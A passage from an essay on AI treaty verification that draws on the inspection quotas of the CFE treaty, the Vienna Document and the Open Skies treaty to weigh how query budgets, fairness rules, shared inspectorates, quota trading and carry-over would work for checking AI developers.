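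| State | Declared objects | First 120 days | Each year of reductions | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 910 | 182 | 91 | 136 |
| Germany | 470 | 94 | 47 | 70 |
| United States (forces in Europe) | 169 | 33 | 16 | 25 |
| Poland | 134 | 26 | 13 | 20 |
| Hungary | 58 | 11 | 5 | 8 |

The table rounds fractions down. The protocol has no rounding rule, but an American government commentary, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspection*, argues that rounding up would exceed the quota. A state with very few objects still had to accept at least one inspection a year, because rounding down would otherwise have exempted Luxembourg, which declared two objects.

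Part of each quota was available for challenge inspections of undeclared sites. A state could refuse a challenge inspection if it gave reasonable assurance that no weapons subject to limits were there. The inspecting states could then use the inspection at a declared site instead, so a refusal did not reduce the total number of inspections.

No state had to accept more than half of its yearly inspection quota from any one inspecting state. According to the American commentary, this mainly protected individual NATO members from the Soviet Union, which had about 60 percent of the Warsaw Pact's objects. Without the limit, one powerful rival could use most of a state's quota and leave few inspections for others.

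Another rule protected troops stationed abroad. If a quarter of the objects in Germany were American, no more than a quarter of the declared-site inspections there could be of American forces. The Soviet Union therefore couldn't use Germany's large quota to inspect mostly American units. The same problem could arise if several AI developers rented space in one data centre, since a rival might use the owner's quota to ask mostly about one tenant.

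### The dispute over what to count

The parties first had to agree on the base to which the percentages would apply. SIPRI records that NATO wanted quotas based on a country's area and the amount of equipment there, while the Warsaw Pact wanted to count units, storage sites and training camps. Outside estimates suggested that NATO's formula would produce about 800 inspections a year in the East and 350 in the West. Under the agreed formula, the long-term quotas came to about 226 inspections in the East and 285 in the West.

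NATO objected that counting sites would distort the quotas, because some states had many sites with small arsenals and others had a few sites with large ones. AI developers could have the same argument over whether to count companies, data centres, training jobs or chips. A company with one large cluster would prefer to count data centres, while a company with many small clusters would prefer to count chips.

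The inspected party may be able to lower its quota by regrouping whatever the parties count. Under the CFE rules, a state could treat battalions within 15 kilometres of each other or of their brigade headquarters as part of the brigade, which left it with fewer objects and a smaller quota. A developer could likewise merge many short jobs into one long record. To prevent this, the agreement would need a fixed definition of a record, or a quota based on something harder to regroup, such as chip-hours.

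A state could also have evaded verification by filling its quota with friendly inspections. Members of the same alliance could inspect each other up to five times a year, and these visits counted against the inspected state's passive quota. Each Warsaw Pact member had five allies, so it could have received 25 friendly inspections a year, more than the entire long-term quota of Bulgaria, Hungary, Poland or Romania. The treaty prohibited states from using such visits to evade verification, but proving the motive for a visit would have been hard. An AI agreement could prevent this by reserving part of each developer's quota for its competitors.

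### Active quotas as a race

The CFE negotiators could not agree on a formula for active quotas, so they left each alliance to divide its own. NATO's members announced active quotas that added up to more than the Warsaw Pact was obliged to accept. The American commentary treats these figures as statements of intent, because inspections had to stop once the passive quotas ran out. This kept NATO flexible, but without coordination, whoever inspects first under such a system has an advantage.

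When many states share a small passive quota, they can use it up early in the year. Under the Vienna Document, a wider European agreement on military transparency, each state can host three inspections a year (Arms Control Association, *The Vienna Document*). On 19 March 2014, during the crisis over Crimea, a Russian official said that other states had used up their inspections in Russia for the year. Ynetnews (2014) reported that a visit planned for the following days would be the last until 2015.

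Using the three inspections early was not necessarily a mistake, because three in a crisis may be more useful than three spread over a quiet year. But it left none for the rest of the year. An AI agreement could avoid this by releasing a quarter of the annual queries every three months, or by reserving some for the end of the year.

The *Treaty on Open Skies* (2002) allows unarmed observation flights over its members. Each state has an active quota, the number of flights it may conduct, and a passive quota, the number it must accept. A state may fly over another as often as the other may fly over it, and its total active quota cannot exceed its total passive quota. No state may use more than half (rounded up) of another's passive quota. Members review the distribution of active quotas every year, and any member has the right to obtain copies of the data from any flight.

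The annual review requires consensus. If members can't agree on a state's active quotas within three weeks, the previous year's distribution remains in force under the treaty. Even so, flights stalled in 2018 after Georgia refused to support the proposed distribution, according to BITS (2018), a research group in Berlin. About a hundred flights normally took place each year, 42 of them over Russia and Belarus. An AI agreement with many members would need a default that took effect automatically, or a dispute over one pair of members could stop inspections for all of them.

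### What counts as a fair share

Equal numbers are simple and look fair, but their effects can be very unequal. Suppose the larger developer in the first example is also the technological leader. Each answer it gives does harm worth 2, because it has more to hide, while each answer from the smaller developer does harm worth 1. Three rules divide the 60 queries as follows:

| Rule | Queries (larger, smaller) | Detection (larger, smaller) | Harm (larger, smaller) |
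|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers | 30, 30 | 79%, 96% | 60, 30 |
| Equal detection | 40, 20 | 87%, 88% | 80, 20 |
| Equal expected loss | 20, 40 | 64%, 99% | 40, 40 |

Equal loss, which the leader would call fair, leaves the leader with a 36 percent chance of hiding a violation. Its rival would call equal detection fair, but that makes the leader bear four times as much harm as the rival. Equal numbers of queries fall between the two and are much easier to verify, which may be why negotiators often choose them.

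Each rule also rewards a different kind of manipulation. Under equal numbers, two companies under common ownership could register as one party and answer 30 queries instead of 60. When the agreement handed out active quotas, they could register separately and ask twice as many questions. Under equal detection, the larger developer could claim that its records were orderly enough for each query to have a 10 percent chance of exposing a violation, when the true chance was 5 percent. It would then answer 30 queries instead of 40, and its true detection probability would fall to 79 percent. Under equal loss, a leader that exaggerated the harm per answer from 2 to 5 would answer only ten queries, and the chance of detecting a violation would be 40 percent.

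Equal detection is the least vulnerable of the three because the parties could test the claim by planting fake violations, but they have no similar test for the value of a secret.

Combining the checks on each developer into one verdict could remove most of this conflict, because more checks would no longer mean more answers. If violations made up 1 percent of the larger developer's records and 2 percent of the smaller one's, the verifier could read 300 random records at the larger and 150 at the smaller. It would have about a 95 percent chance of finding a violation at each, and each developer would release only a single pass or fail. The larger developer's one bit might still be worth more than the smaller one's, but the difference would be far smaller than with 40 separate answers.

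### One inspectorate for everyone

A shared inspectorate could use the whole passive quota without duplication and give every member the same evidence. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), an arms control research centre at Uppsala University, compares two such inspectorates, the OPCW for chemical weapons and the IAEA for nuclear material, with the superpowers' inspections of each other's missile factories. The OPCW employs about 100 inspectors, and the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. The centre expects a multilateral AI treaty to need a hybrid of the existing models.

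The inspectorate could protect secrets better than five states asking separately. It might receive 40 detailed verdicts and tell its members only whether the developer had passed, which would reveal one bit to them instead of 80. But its staff would know the detailed verdicts, and some might pass them to their governments, as the CIA's penetration of the inspection teams in Iraq showed. An automated verifier that released only the combined verdict would give the details to no one.

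Members would also have to accept the inspectorate's choice of questions. A state with secret intelligence about one data centre might not want to reveal it to an organisation that included the suspect's allies. The agreement could therefore give most of the passive quota to the inspectorate and reserve a few queries for individual states. For example, the inspectorate could have 30 queries and each of five states could have two, which would keep the total at 40.

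A shared body would take time to build. *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, 2026) finds that the strongest predictor of the kind of inspector an arms control agreement uses is whether the agreement is bilateral or multilateral. It recommends starting with oversight of AI laboratories by individual governments while preparing a multilateral institution. That order is practical, but a developer that operates in several countries would need a total limit from the start, since each government might otherwise set its own budget.

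### Trading queries

Some parties will want more queries than they have, and others fewer. The Open Skies treaty lets a state transfer its active quota to others if the state they would fly over agrees. The CFE rules were less clear. SIPRI says that states could transfer active quotas. According to the American commentary, the rules did not explicitly provide for this, but nothing prevented states from amending the quotas they had announced.

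Trading doesn't raise the limit on leakage if the passive quota stays fixed, but it can make the answers more valuable. Five states with eight queries each would probably ask about different things. One state that bought all 40 could use each answer to choose the next question and concentrate on a single secret. Capping each state at half the quota would limit it to 20 queries, unless it paid its allies to ask the other 20.

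Requiring the inspected party's consent, as Open Skies does, is a reasonable safeguard against this, but it also lets that party block a transfer to the state most likely to detect a violation. A shared inspectorate could approve transfers instead, or the agreement could permit them only between states with no developer competing with the inspected one.

### Saving unused queries

If unused queries expire at the end of a quarter, the verifying party has a reason to use them all. Suppose it needs 25 of its 40 queries to settle its concerns. It might use the other 15 on questions of commercial interest, which could reveal up to 30 more bits. It would have less reason to do this if it could save unused queries for later, although a party mainly looking for secrets would still ask everything it could.

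Saving queries also lets the verifying party respond to a serious suspicion. If each query has a 5 percent chance of detecting a violation, 40 queries give an 87 percent chance and 60 give 95 percent. But saving leaves fewer queries for ordinary quarters, and a party that asks only 20 has a 64 percent chance of detecting a violation. If a rival knew how many queries the party was using, and only a chance of at least 80 percent would deter it, 20 queries would be too few.

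Letting a verifying party save unused queries without limit is risky for the inspected party. A verifying party that asked nothing for three quarters could make 160 queries in the fourth and learn up to 320 bits. The yearly total would be no higher, but all 160 queries could arrive just before the release of an important model. Wiesner's proposal for a five-year test-ban quota with a yearly maximum dealt with a similar problem. A limit of 60 queries per quarter would cap leakage at 120 bits per quarter and still allow a 95 percent chance of detection in an emergency.

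The CFE protocol set its quotas separately for each period, and its quota rules had no provision for carrying unused inspections forward. That makes sense for tanks, which are usually still there the following year. For AI, carrying queries forward is most useful if developers have to keep old records.

The parties also need to decide whether a failed query counts against the budget. Under Open Skies, a flight that the observed state prohibits does not count against either side's quota. A flight cut short by bad weather normally counts. If the observed state's aircraft or sensors cause the failure, the observing state may choose whether to count the flight, but it can keep the data only if it counts the flight.

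An AI agreement could copy this rule. If the inspected party's equipment caused an "error", the verifying party could either use up the query and keep any partial answer, or discard the answer and ask again. The inspected party would then gain nothing by causing breakdowns, and the verifying party could not collect partial answers without using up queries. As with other faults, the agreement would also have to limit the number of repeats that don't count against the budget.
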